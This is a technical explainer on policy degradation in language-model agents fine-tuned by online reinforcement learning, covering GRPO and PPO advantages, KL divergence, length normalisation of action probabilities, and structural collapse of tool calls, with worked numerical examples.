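# Policy degradation in language-model agents fine-tuned through online interaction, and methods for stabilising their action distributions

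## How a language model learns by acting, and what it means for it to get worse

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Besides powering chatbots, it can work as an agent. It reads a description of a situation and writes a command, then a program carries out the command and reports what happened. That program and whatever it controls make up the environment, which may be a web browser, a code repository or a simulated kitchen.

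In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a language-model agent is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Online fine-tuning updates a pretrained model on data it produces by acting in an environment during training. The updates make outputs more probable if they led to good results and less probable if they led to bad ones. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters completed 14.8% of a set of simulated household chores before training and 90.8% afterwards.

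The same updates can damage abilities that the success rate does not measure. The model may begin to write commands that the environment cannot read, or lose the ability to follow instructions in other settings. Policy degradation is the general name for such losses, and understanding the training cycle helps define exactly what counts as one.

### One training cycle

Much of this research uses *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a household simulator that pairs a 3D simulation with a text version of the same rooms. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or placing two objects. The agent types short commands, such as `open fridge 1`, and receives templated sentences in reply. If a command fails, the reply is just "Nothing happens".

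In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ALFWorld. The model also receives a picture of the room, but the procedure can be understood from the text alone. In one example, the task is to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The prompt states the task and describes an open cabinet containing a pan, a kettle, an apple, a knife and several other things, but no mug. It then lists the 49 admissible actions, meaning the commands available at that moment, from `go to countertop 1` to `take apple 1 from cabinet 1`. The prompt ends with an instruction to reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read easily, with the field "thoughts" first and the field "action" second.

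A sensible reply would state under "thoughts" that the cabinet holds no mug and that the countertop is worth checking, then end with `"action": "go to countertop 1"`. The free text is the reasoning, and the environment executes only the command, which is the action.

Next a parser, which is ordinary code, searches the reply for the "action" label and passes the command on. When it finds no legal command, Zhai and colleagues' parser picks a legal one at random so that the episode can continue. This is convenient for training but makes problems harder to diagnose, because an agent whose output has become unreadable still moves around the kitchen and occasionally does something useful by chance.

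The environment then returns a new observation, the training program builds a new prompt from it, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of turns. Feng and colleagues print a complete episode in which one of their trained agents, which marks its reasoning and action with tags instead of JSON, has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent tries the fridge, finds no egg, tries one countertop and then another, and picks up an egg. It then carries the egg to the microwave, opens the door, heats the egg, walks to the first countertop and puts the egg down. The agent uses ten of the fifty turns it is allowed.

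Most of the reward comes at the end of an episode. Feng and colleagues give 10 for success and 0 for failure, and subtract 0.1 for each invalid action. Zhai and colleagues give 50 for completing the task, 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for an inadmissible action. Neither scheme scores the reasoning, so a mistake there can go unpenalised. At the eighth turn of the egg episode, the agent writes in its reasoning that the egg is on the countertop, although it is carrying the egg. Its next command, `heat egg 1 with microwave 1`, is still correct, and the episode succeeds.

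After collecting a batch of experience, the training program updates the model's weights and collects the next batch with the updated model. Zhai and colleagues update after every 1,024 turns, and Feng and colleagues after every 128 episodes.

WebShop, a simulated shopping site with over 1.1 million products, is the other environment that recurs in this literature. Agents search, click and buy, and Feng and colleagues limit them to 15 turns. In one episode they print, the task is to buy a men's tuxedo shirt. The agent opens the page of a T-shirt and notes in its reasoning at the third turn that the product type does not match. It then selects the right colour and size. At the fifth turn it restates the whole request, including the tuxedo shirt, but checks off only colour, size and price, and then buys the T-shirt.

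### From reward to update

Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good replies. Each update makes those replies more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhai and colleagues collected such replies for ALFWorld from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and trained on them for one pass so that reinforcement learning would start from a model with a reasonable command of the format. An agent that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. Their model completed 17.7% of tasks after the supervised stage and 21.7% at the peak of reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which already follow instructions.

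The reward-based stage rests on the policy gradient. For an output $y$ in situation $s$, the update moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the output and $A$ is the advantage. The gradient is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes along it and a negative one pushes against it.

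The advantage expresses how much better an attempt scored than the average attempt at the same task. Zhai and colleagues estimate it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains an additional network to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way for mathematics problems, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the group supplies its own average. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

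$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the egg task, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If four succeed, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31, so the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

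The jump from 1 to 2.65 is partly a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result. When Feng and colleagues left the division out, success rose on some of the harder tasks and did not clearly change on the rest. They suspect that, on those harder tasks, the division exaggerates gradients and makes updates less stable.

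In its basic form, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so the sentence that gave the wrong location for the egg gets the same advantage as the command that heated it. Feng and colleagues' own method, GiGPO, also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, which distinguishes good actions from bad ones more finely. But it still cannot reward a true sentence over a false one when both precede the same successful command.

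The recipe has changed little since then. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) still uses 16 tasks per update with eight attempts each. Scores have risen mainly through better ways of assigning credit. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 90.1% on ALFWorld with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 75.8% for plain GRPO.

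### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To see what training has changed, researchers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, usually from just before online fine-tuning. GRPO also uses this copy during training, when it subtracts a penalty from its objective that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

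$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Suppose only two actions are possible, going to the fridge and going to the countertop. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.37. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical.

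The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51. The difference between the two orders grows when the trained policy almost stops taking an action. If the probability of the countertop falls to 0.001, the divergence is 0.69 with the trained policy first and 2.76 with the reference model first. GRPO puts the trained policy first, which weights each action by how often the trained policy takes it, so an action it has almost stopped taking adds little to the penalty.

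Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is, with no reference model involved:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a).$$

The even split has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two actions, and the 0.9/0.1 split has an entropy of 0.33. Training that raises the success rate normally lowers entropy, because the policy stops choosing actions that fail, so low entropy alone is not a sign of damage. A policy can also be damaged while its entropy stays the same. If it goes from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9, its preference has reversed, with a KL divergence of 1.76, but its entropy is still 0.33.

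### When a policy gets worse

Policy degradation, then, is a loss during online fine-tuning of something that the model could do before, or earlier in the run. An explicit measure comes from research on simulated robots. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, studied policies that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue to learn by acting. With $p_0$ for the score at the start of fine-tuning and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the scores during it, they define degradation as

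$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}.$$

An agent whose success rate starts at 40% and falls to 30% at its lowest has a degradation of (30 − 40)/40 = −0.25, a loss of a quarter of its starting rate.

Wang and colleagues found that such drops are common. They fine-tuned near-optimal policies with several methods, some designed to protect the starting policy, and performance fell with every method in at least one of two environments. Better starting policies tended to lose more performance. More conservative algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned slowly afterwards. Nearly every stabilising method for language models involves the same trade-off.

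I would apply the formula to language models more readily than the explanation. Wang and colleagues propose that one cause is a learned estimate of future reward that is far too optimistic about situations missing from the original dataset, but GRPO doesn't use such an estimate. They also suggest that new training overwrites what the network had learned, and this explanation applies equally to language models.

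The formula can also overstate degradation when scores are noisy, because it uses the worst one. Zhai and colleagues measure ALFWorld success over 200 episodes. If an agent with a constant true success rate of 40% were tested this way 25 times, its worst score would typically be about 33%, and the formula would give a degradation of 17% even though the agent had not changed. Low starting scores cause a similar problem. By this measure, an untrained agent that slips from 4% to 3% has degraded as much as one that falls from 40% to 30%.

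The formula's larger limitation is that it detects degradation only in the score it is applied to. Suppose an agent's ALFWorld success rate rises from 40% to 70% without ever falling. The formula shows no degradation in that score. But the same model may now follow format instructions less reliably outside the household task. For example, it might answer a request for a numbered list with a "thoughts" field and an "action" field. If its compliance with such instructions has fallen from 90% to 60%, the formula gives −0.33 for that score.

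The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of models for software work, states that reinforcement learning tends to make models stop following constraints in the system prompt, such as output formats and restrictions on tools, unless the training data explicitly teach them to do so. This loss is not inevitable. *Rufus-Air* (2026) repeatedly tested a model on unrelated benchmarks during a stage of training on general tool use. The model's score rose from 74.0 to 83.8 on a customer-service test for agents, and from 94.7 to 96.2 on IFEval, which tests compliance with checkable instructions. This is a favourable case, because the stage was short and came directly after one devoted to instruction following.

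Forgetting of this kind is one of four types of damage that need separate tests. The most obvious of the other three is malformed output. A subtler one is an action that contradicts the reasoning before it, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, lists as "action mismatch". In *TCPO*, Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025) observed this mismatch after online training. Finally, reasoning can turn into a template that is only weakly related to the input. *RAGEN-2* (2026) discusses this problem and notes that average scores can look stable while it happens.

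| Damage | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural collapse: output that the environment cannot read | The "action" field is missing | Count the replies that the parser rejects, before it substitutes a random command |
| Actions that do not follow from the reasoning | The reasoning settles on the fridge and the command opens a drawer | Compare each command with the one that the reasoning recommends |
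| Template collapse: reasoning that varies between samples but ignores the situation | The wording changes, but any of the texts would suit any task | Check whether each reasoning text can be matched to the prompt that produced it |
| Forgetting: lost abilities outside the training task | The model no longer keeps to a requested format in ordinary conversation | Run a fixed set of other tests before and during training |

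These failures affect the training reward to different degrees. A broken command usually sets the agent back, if only by wasting a turn. A mismatched action lowers the reward when the action is bad, but an agent can reason badly, act well and still receive the full reward. The score may keep rising despite template reasoning in an environment where a few routines solve most tasks. Forgetting doesn't affect the reward as long as the training task never requires the lost ability.

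### The agent's outputs as its own input

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data are fixed, so if the model gets worse halfway through, the next batch still contains the same good demonstrations. An agent trained online lacks this safeguard because its own outputs feed back into it in two ways.

A poor command can affect later ones within the same episode because it stays in the context. Feng and colleagues' prompt repeats the last two observations and the actions that the agent took, so the model reads a poor command again on the next turns. Shridhar and colleagues described the typical result years earlier with a much smaller agent. The reply "Nothing happens" doesn't indicate what went wrong, and an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to issue the failed one again. Feng and colleagues carry forward only commands and observations, whereas an earlier system, RAGEN,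 kept the whole episode in the context, including the reasoning, so a badly reasoned turn could affect the model for longer.

The other route is through the training data, because each policy learns from a batch of the previous policy's actions. This can help the agent improve. Feng and colleagues found that at the tenth update, many states were visited ten or more times across the eight attempts at a task, a sign of loops and useless moves. By update 75, such states were less common and success was rising.

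By update 140, most states had six to eight visits, about one per attempt, so all eight attempts were now doing much the same thing. Feng and colleagues read this as a coherent and robust policy, which is fair given success above 80%, but it also means the batches contain little variety. An action with a probability of 0.1 has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight independent attempts, while one with a probability of 0.01 has an 8% chance. Reward can directly strengthen only outputs that the policy still produces, so a useful behaviour that becomes rare enough gets no further direct support. It may still recover indirectly, since outputs share the same weights and an update to one shifts the others, but the reward does not steer this recovery.

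## What the probability of an action is for a language model

Policy gradients, KL penalties and entropy are all computed from the probabilities of actions, but a language model directly gives only the probability of each next token. The environment receives a command that a parser extracts from the finished text, and many texts can lead to the same command. For example, one reply might include the observation that the cabinet holds no mug and another that mugs are often on countertops, and both might end in `go to countertop 1`.

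Strictly, the probability of a command is the combined probability of every text from which the parser extracts it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{y:\, f(y) = a} \pi(y \mid s),$$

where $f$ is the parser. Nobody can compute this sum for free text. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a phone-control agent with six types of action. With a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, $32{,}100^{100}$ possible texts lie behind those six actions. Most tokens hardly affect the result. When the researchers blanked out one token at a time, fewer than 10% of tokens mattered much to the extracted action and more than 80% had little effect. Their test keeps the rest of the text as it was, though, so it misses the influence of an early sentence on what the model writes next.

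Working systems replace the sum with something they can calculate, and their choices affect how stable training is.

### Scoring a fixed list of commands

One solution is to avoid free text altogether. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 780 million parameters in a text version of a simple grid world. The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Their method, GLAM, takes each command in turn and looks up the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens after the prompt. The score of a command with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product

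$$P(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

GLAM then divides each command's product by the sum of all six products, so that the results add up to 1, and samples a command from that distribution.

Carta and colleagues considered two alternatives to scoring each command. The model could write freely, with an improvised rule for text that matches no command, or it could have a new output layer with one output per command. Scoring needs no such rule and directly uses what the model has already learned about language, but it takes more computation. A new output layer needs one pass through the model per turn, while GLAM needs one for every command, which would mean 49 passes for the ALFWorld prompt with the missing mug.

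In 2023, an agent trained with GLAM passed an 80% success rate after 250,000 steps, while two comparison agents that had to learn largely from scratch were still below 20% after 1.5 million. But GLAM assigns a probability to the wording of a command rather than to the action it produces. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms after training, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the success rate fell by 87%, to 12%.

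### Correcting for length

Each extra token multiplies a command's probability by a number below 1, so longer commands tend to score lower. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a kitchen game in which the agent should pick up a tomato but could also serve a dish. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes these are the only two commands.

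| Command | Word probabilities | Product | Resulting policy | Product normalised by words | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the tomato | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.140 | 46% | 0.612 | 53% |
| serve the dish | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.162 | 54% | 0.545 | 47% |

The model is two and a half times as likely to begin with "pick" as with "serve", yet the product favours serving. Tan and colleagues' method, TWOSOME, corrects this by dividing the log-probability of each command by its number of words $W$:

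$$\log \tilde{P}(a \mid s) = \frac{\log P(a \mid s)}{W}.$$

This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the word probabilities. TWOSOME then makes the scores add up to 1, as GLAM does.

Dividing an action's log-probability by its number of tokens would overcorrect. In the kitchen game, the model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first token usually has a probability of up to 0.2, but "op" then follows with a probability of 0.9–0.99. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, their product is 0.095, and normalising by two tokens raises the score to 0.31. A one-token command with a probability of 0.2 would then rank below "chop", although the model is about twice as likely to write it. Normalising by words leaves "chop" at 0.095 because it is one word.

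Tan and colleagues compared the variants on two kitchen tasks and two household tasks, with three runs each. Without normalisation, the agent learned quickly, but then its performance dropped suddenly and severely in three of the four tasks. With word normalisation, it learned the best policy in all four. Token normalisation was more stable than no normalisation but slower on the kitchen tasks. The model, rewards and training algorithm were the same throughout, so the definition of an action's probability can contribute to policy degradation.

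Equal treatment of long and short commands may not explain the whole benefit, because normalisation also flattens the distribution, even between commands of equal length. For example, if the token probabilities of two four-word commands multiply to 0.16 and 0.01, the plain product gives a policy of 94% and 6%, while word normalisation gives 67% and 33%. The higher entropy keeps the agent trying alternatives, which could prevent some collapses by itself. Token normalisation flattens the distribution at least as much, which would fit its slower learning.

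### When the model writes its reasoning first

An agent that reasons before it acts produces a different text each time, so a fixed list no longer covers its output. Zhai and colleagues faced this problem in their system, RL4VLM, and began by splitting the log-probability of the whole reply into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid s) = \log \pi(\text{reasoning} \mid s) + \log \pi(\text{action} \mid s, \text{reasoning}).$$

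In ALFWorld, the log-probability averaged −20.3 for the reasoning part and −0.4 for the action part over 1,000 samples. These correspond to probabilities of about one in 650 million and 0.67. The reasoning has such a low probability because it is long and the model could have phrased it in many other ways. In the four card and number games that Zhai and colleagues also used, the log-probability of the action part rounds to 0.0, so the command is almost certain once the model has written its reasoning.

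If training treated the whole reply as the action, the wording of the reasoning would dominate the number, although the parser reads only the command. RL4VLM therefore multiplies the reasoning part by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \lambda \log \pi(\text{reasoning} \mid s) + \log \pi(\text{action} \mid s, \text{reasoning}).$$

| λ | Reasoning part | Action part | Total | Share from reasoning |
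|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.3 | −0.4 | −20.7 | 98% |
| 0.3 | −6.09 | −0.4 | −6.49 | 94% |
| 0.2 (used in ALFWorld) | −4.06 | −0.4 | −4.46 | 91% |
| 0.02 | −0.41 | −0.4 | −0.81 | 50% |

Scaling by λ makes the total much smaller but barely changes the balance between its two parts. They would be equal only at a λ of about 0.02, far below any value that worked.

Zhai and colleagues tested a range of λ values on NumberLine, a game in which the agent moves a number towards a target by adding or subtracting 1. Training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 and failed at 0.7 and above or at 0.1 and below. They attribute the failure at high values to the reasoning tokens having too much influence, and the failure at low values to losing the reasoning's contribution. The averages support the second explanation. When an action's probability is already close to 1, an update can change it very little,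 so nearly all the learning has to happen through the reasoning, which a tiny λ prevents. Removing the reasoning altogether cut peak success on NumberLine from 89.4% to 26.9%.

The factor λ also affects how large an update appears. PPO limits updates using the probability ratio, which is the probability of an output under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If an update makes each of 40 reasoning tokens 1% more probable, the ratio for the reasoning is 1.49 with λ = 1 but only 1.13 with λ = 0.3, even though the model has changed by the same amount.

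A value of λ that works for one model may not suit another. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (Bredis, Dereka and colleagues, 2025) reports results for RL4VLM on a navigation task, with four random seeds per setting. A model from the Qwen family reached 98% success with λ = 0.35 and 93% with λ = 0.5. A smaller Gemma model reached 55% with λ = 0.35 and 82% with λ = 0.5, but its results varied so much between seeds that the gap is uncertain.

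Their own method has no λ. It computes a separate probability ratio for each token and gives all tokens of a turn the same advantage, so it never adds reasoning and action into one number. It reached 98% with Qwen and 93% with Gemma. The Qwen result only equals that of the best λ, so the gain there is not having to search for one. The method still has the imbalance in length because it averages over tokens. In a reply with 50 reasoning tokens and 5 action tokens, the reasoning supplies 91% of the terms.

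### When an unreadable reply earns a reward

All these definitions assume that the executed command came from the model's text. RL4VLM breaks this assumption when it replaces an unreadable reply with a random command. The update still pairs the resulting reward with the probability of the text the model wrote.

Suppose the agent looking for a mug writes a rambling reply with no "action" label. The parser draws `go to countertop 1` at random from the 49 admissible commands, the mug is there, and the episode succeeds. The advantage is positive, so the update makes the rambling reply more probable. Zhai and colleagues' penalty for inadmissible commands does not apply, because the random draw is always admissible. The scaled formula doesn't fit this case properly either, since it needs a boundary between reasoning and action that the reply may not contain.

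If malformed text triggers a random command, training should make such text rarer when the agent is competent, because the agent's own choices beat random ones on average. This no longer holds when the agent is doing badly. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command makes no progress, while a random command has some chance of breaking the loop, so malformed text has the higher expected reward.

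*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept both the random substitute and λ, and describes invalid formats and excessive repetition as common in this kind of training. It added a reward for a valid format at every step and a penalty for repetition, and reports that the format became much more stable. GLAM and TWOSOME avoid the problem because they only score commands from a list, but this also means their success rates don't show whether the model could still write a valid command unaided.

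### Credit for each token of a command

Even when the command is valid, its overall probability doesn't determine which tokens an update should make more or less likely. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of "Walk to kitchen", which competes with two other commands that differ only in the last word. Suppose "Walk to" has a probability of 0.6 and "kitchen" then has a probability of 1/3, so the command has a probability of 0.2. An update could raise this to 0.3 by raising the probability of "kitchen" to 0.5. It could also do so by raising the probability of "Walk to" to 0.9, which would leave the probabilities of the three destinations after "Walk to" unchanged.

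This objection applies more to a plain product of token probabilities than to the normalised policies of GLAM and TWOSOME. Dividing by the total over the list of commands cancels any factor they all share, so if every command began with "Walk to", making that phrase more probable would not change the policy. The problem remains when only some commands begin with the phrase, because making it more probable then raises the probability of the wrong destinations as well as the right one.

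Wen and colleagues' method, POAD, gives each token its own advantage. An additional network predicts the future reward after every token, and a token's advantage is based on how much the token changes the prediction. If the predicted reward starts at 0.5, stays there after "Walk" and "to", and rises to 0.9 after "kitchen", then "kitchen" gets an advantage of 0.4 and the other two tokens get zero.

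The obvious way of training such a network, which counts each token as a step, brings the length bias back. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.95 for every step of delay, so that the agent prefers quick solutions. With that factor, the first token of a 10-token command receives 63% of the reward that follows the command, and the first token of a 128-token command receives about 0.15%. The training objective therefore favours short commands and gives more weight to late tokens, although neither preference is part of the task.

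POAD removes the discount within a command and keeps it between commands. With $V$ for the predicted future reward, $w_{1:j}$ for the first $j$ tokens of a command, $R$ for the reward, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $s'$ for the next situation, the training targets are

$$V(s, w_{1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(s, w_{1:j+1}) & \text{before the last token,} \\ R + \gamma V(s') & \text{at the last token.} \end{cases}$$

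Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy under these targets is also the best policy when each command counts as a single decision.

On the same kitchen and household tasks, POAD matched or exceeded TWOSOME's final performance, learned faster and varied less across three runs. The version that discounts every token did worse, and its disadvantage grew as the researchers strengthened the discount within commands. As the analysis predicts, the disadvantage was also larger on data-science tasks, where an action is a piece of code of up to 128 tokens. TWOSOME cannot run on these tasks because no list could contain every possible program. Both teams found no significant loss of general language ability after training. POAD's extra precision depends on a network that predicts reward after every token, and GRPO has no such network.

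### What a stabilising method can hold fixed

A method that keeps a policy close to its reference model can compare their next-token distributions at every position or the probabilities they assign to the whole reply. This choice affects which changes the method resists. The two comparisons are closely related, because the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the trained policy writes. A token-by-token comparison can treat reasoning and action differently. If all tokens have equal weight, both comparisons mostly constrain the reasoning, including harmless changes to its wording.

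Comparing only the actions ignores wording, but it can miss serious damage. Suppose the reference model recommends the fridge in half of its reasoning texts and the countertop in the other half, and follows its recommendation 98% of the time. After training, the agent writes the same reasoning but follows it only 2% of the time. It still goes to each place half the time, so the divergence between the overall action distributions is 0, although the divergence between the action distributions given the reasoning is 3.74.

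Constraining actions given reasoning would catch this reversal while leaving the agent free to reason differently. Jiao and colleagues do this with action policy consistency (APC), which penalises changes in the probability of an action given the reasoning that precedes it.

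## Malformed and degenerate output

A policy's actions can be compared with those of its reference model only if the policy still produces actions. In structural collapse, its output no longer follows a format the environment can parse. An agent looking for a mug may still identify the right cupboard, but if its replies lack an "action" field, its success rate falls just as it would if it could no longer work out where mugs are kept.

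A simple product separates the two losses. Let $F$ be the event that every reply in an episode has a valid form, and suppose that an episode with a broken reply always fails. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(F) \times P(\text{success} \mid F).$$

An agent's success rate is the probability that all its replies in an episode are well formed, multiplied by the probability that it completes the task when they are. Structural collapse lowers the first probability, and a loss of task competence lowers the second. An agent with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 succeeds in 57% of episodes. If the first probability drops to 0.1, success drops to 6%, although the agent is as competent as before. The first probability falls as episodes get longer, because each reply is another chance for a formatting error. An agent that formats each reply correctly with a probability of 0.98 gets through ten replies without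 an error 82% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.9 does so only 35% of the time.

Output can also degenerate without breaking the format, for example by repeating sentences or inventing details. Such degeneration often accompanies structural collapse, whereas in template collapse the text can stay fluent and well formed.

### How tool calls fall apart

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined structural collapse in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent calls functions over several turns of conversation, for example to book a flight and then post about it. The reward was 1 if the whole interaction passed the benchmark's checks on the final state and the calls made, and 0 otherwise.

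In these models' native format, a tool call consists of an opening marker, a JSON object with the function's name and arguments, and a closing marker. Another marker ends the turn. These markers are control tokens, which structure the output for the program that parses it. The model assigns them probabilities as it does for any other token, so reinforcement learning can change how often they appear.

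Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four states. Two are healthy: a well-formed tool call and an ordinary natural-language reply. "Polluted" text has tool markers inside ordinary sentences, or a call without its closing marker. "Collapsed" output has almost no content and is typically just the marker that opens a call followed by the one that ends the turn.

Under plain GRPO, Qwen2.5 at first kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Fragments of tool calls then began to appear in its replies, and eventually the empty call became its dominant output. The reward dropped suddenly while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The model's score fell from 3.5% before training to 0% at the end. Qwen3 was more stable at first, but its score still fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

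To find out whether the collapsed model could still call tools, the researchers tested the Qwen2.5 models on ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools and its own call template. The collapsed model scored 0% in Qwen's native format but 24.75% with ACEBench's template, close to the untrained model's 26%. It had therefore kept much of its ability to choose a function and fill in its arguments, but could not use that ability in the native format.

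This doesn't show that the ability to complete multi-step tasks survived, because both models scored 0% on ACEBench's multi-turn questions in the same template and so had no measured ability to lose. There is also no sign that the broken format was hiding anything useful the collapsed model had learned.

### Supervision during reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues then tried several ways of adding supervision. In one, they ran supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. In another, they replaced one of the eight attempts at each question with the reference solution. In a third, they gave the model hints during two of the eight attempts, then computed the update as if the model had made those attempts without hints.

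The remaining two methods alternate between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. One collects the questions that the agent failed on every attempt and trains on their reference solutions. The other also trains on written reflections, in which a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, analyses the agent's mistakes and describes similar cases.

The table gives the percentage scores at the end of training. The two ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5 only.

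| Training | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, native format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with one reference solution per group | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.5 |
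| GRPO alternating with solutions to failed questions | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Only the alternating methods beat supervised fine-tuning by a clear margin on Qwen2.5, and only one of them did so on Qwen3. Mixing reference solutions or hinted attempts into the GRPO batch hardly helped. Hao and colleagues suggest that such text shifts the model too abruptly towards outputs it would not have produced, and the KL divergence was indeed much higher in these runs.

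Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO prevented Qwen2.5 from collapsing, but not Qwen3. The reported cause is a small mismatch between the formats taught in the two stages. Qwen3 normally reasons inside special markers, and the reinforcement learning prompt included an empty reasoning block to turn this off. The demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning had no such block.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the BFCL score but reduced the ACEBench score in the unfamiliar template to 0% (last column), the reverse of what happened under GRPO. It tied the model's tool use to one syntax. Alternating training reduced the score less, but even with reflections the model kept under half of its original score. A high score in the training format is therefore poor evidence that a remedy has preserved tool use in general.

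### When failed attempts penalise good calls

Hao and colleagues identify the faulty tokens but say less about why the reward reinforces them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proposes that a related decline comes from how multi-turn GRPO distributes credit.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems and allowed it to run Python code. Accuracy peaked at 38.95% at update 200 and fell to 26.64% by update 500, below the 35% achieved by a reference without tools. The model used tools in 68% of attempts up to the peak and 72% afterwards, but the share of calls that executed successfully fell from 69% to 48%. Failed execution is a broader category than structural collapse, because a call with intact markers can still contain faulty code.

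Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a call that runs perfectly counts as bad if the final answer is wrong. Positive and negative credit need not cancel out over the tool calls. In this version of GRPO, each attempt's reward enters the mean and standard deviation once per turn, which makes the advantages sum to zero over turns. The total credit for tool-call tokens is then

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right),$$

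where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens that the model wrote, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward over turns. The terms $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. The total is negative whenever incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn.

Suppose one attempt makes one tool call and answers correctly, while another makes three and answers wrongly. Each call is 40 tokens long. The correct attempt averages 20 tool-call tokens per turn and the incorrect one 30. Their advantages are +1.41 and −0.71, so the correct attempt's call contributes 40 × 1.41 = 56.6 and the incorrect attempt's three calls contribute −120 × 0.71 = −84.9. The sum is negative even though all the calls are the same length.

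Retries make this pattern common. When its first tool call failed, the trained model called a tool again on the next turn 89% of the time, compared with 12% when the first call succeeded. Incorrect attempts averaged 1.13 tool calls up to update 200 and 2.03 afterwards, while correct attempts stayed at about 1.15. A successful retry also gets negative credit if the final answer is wrong.

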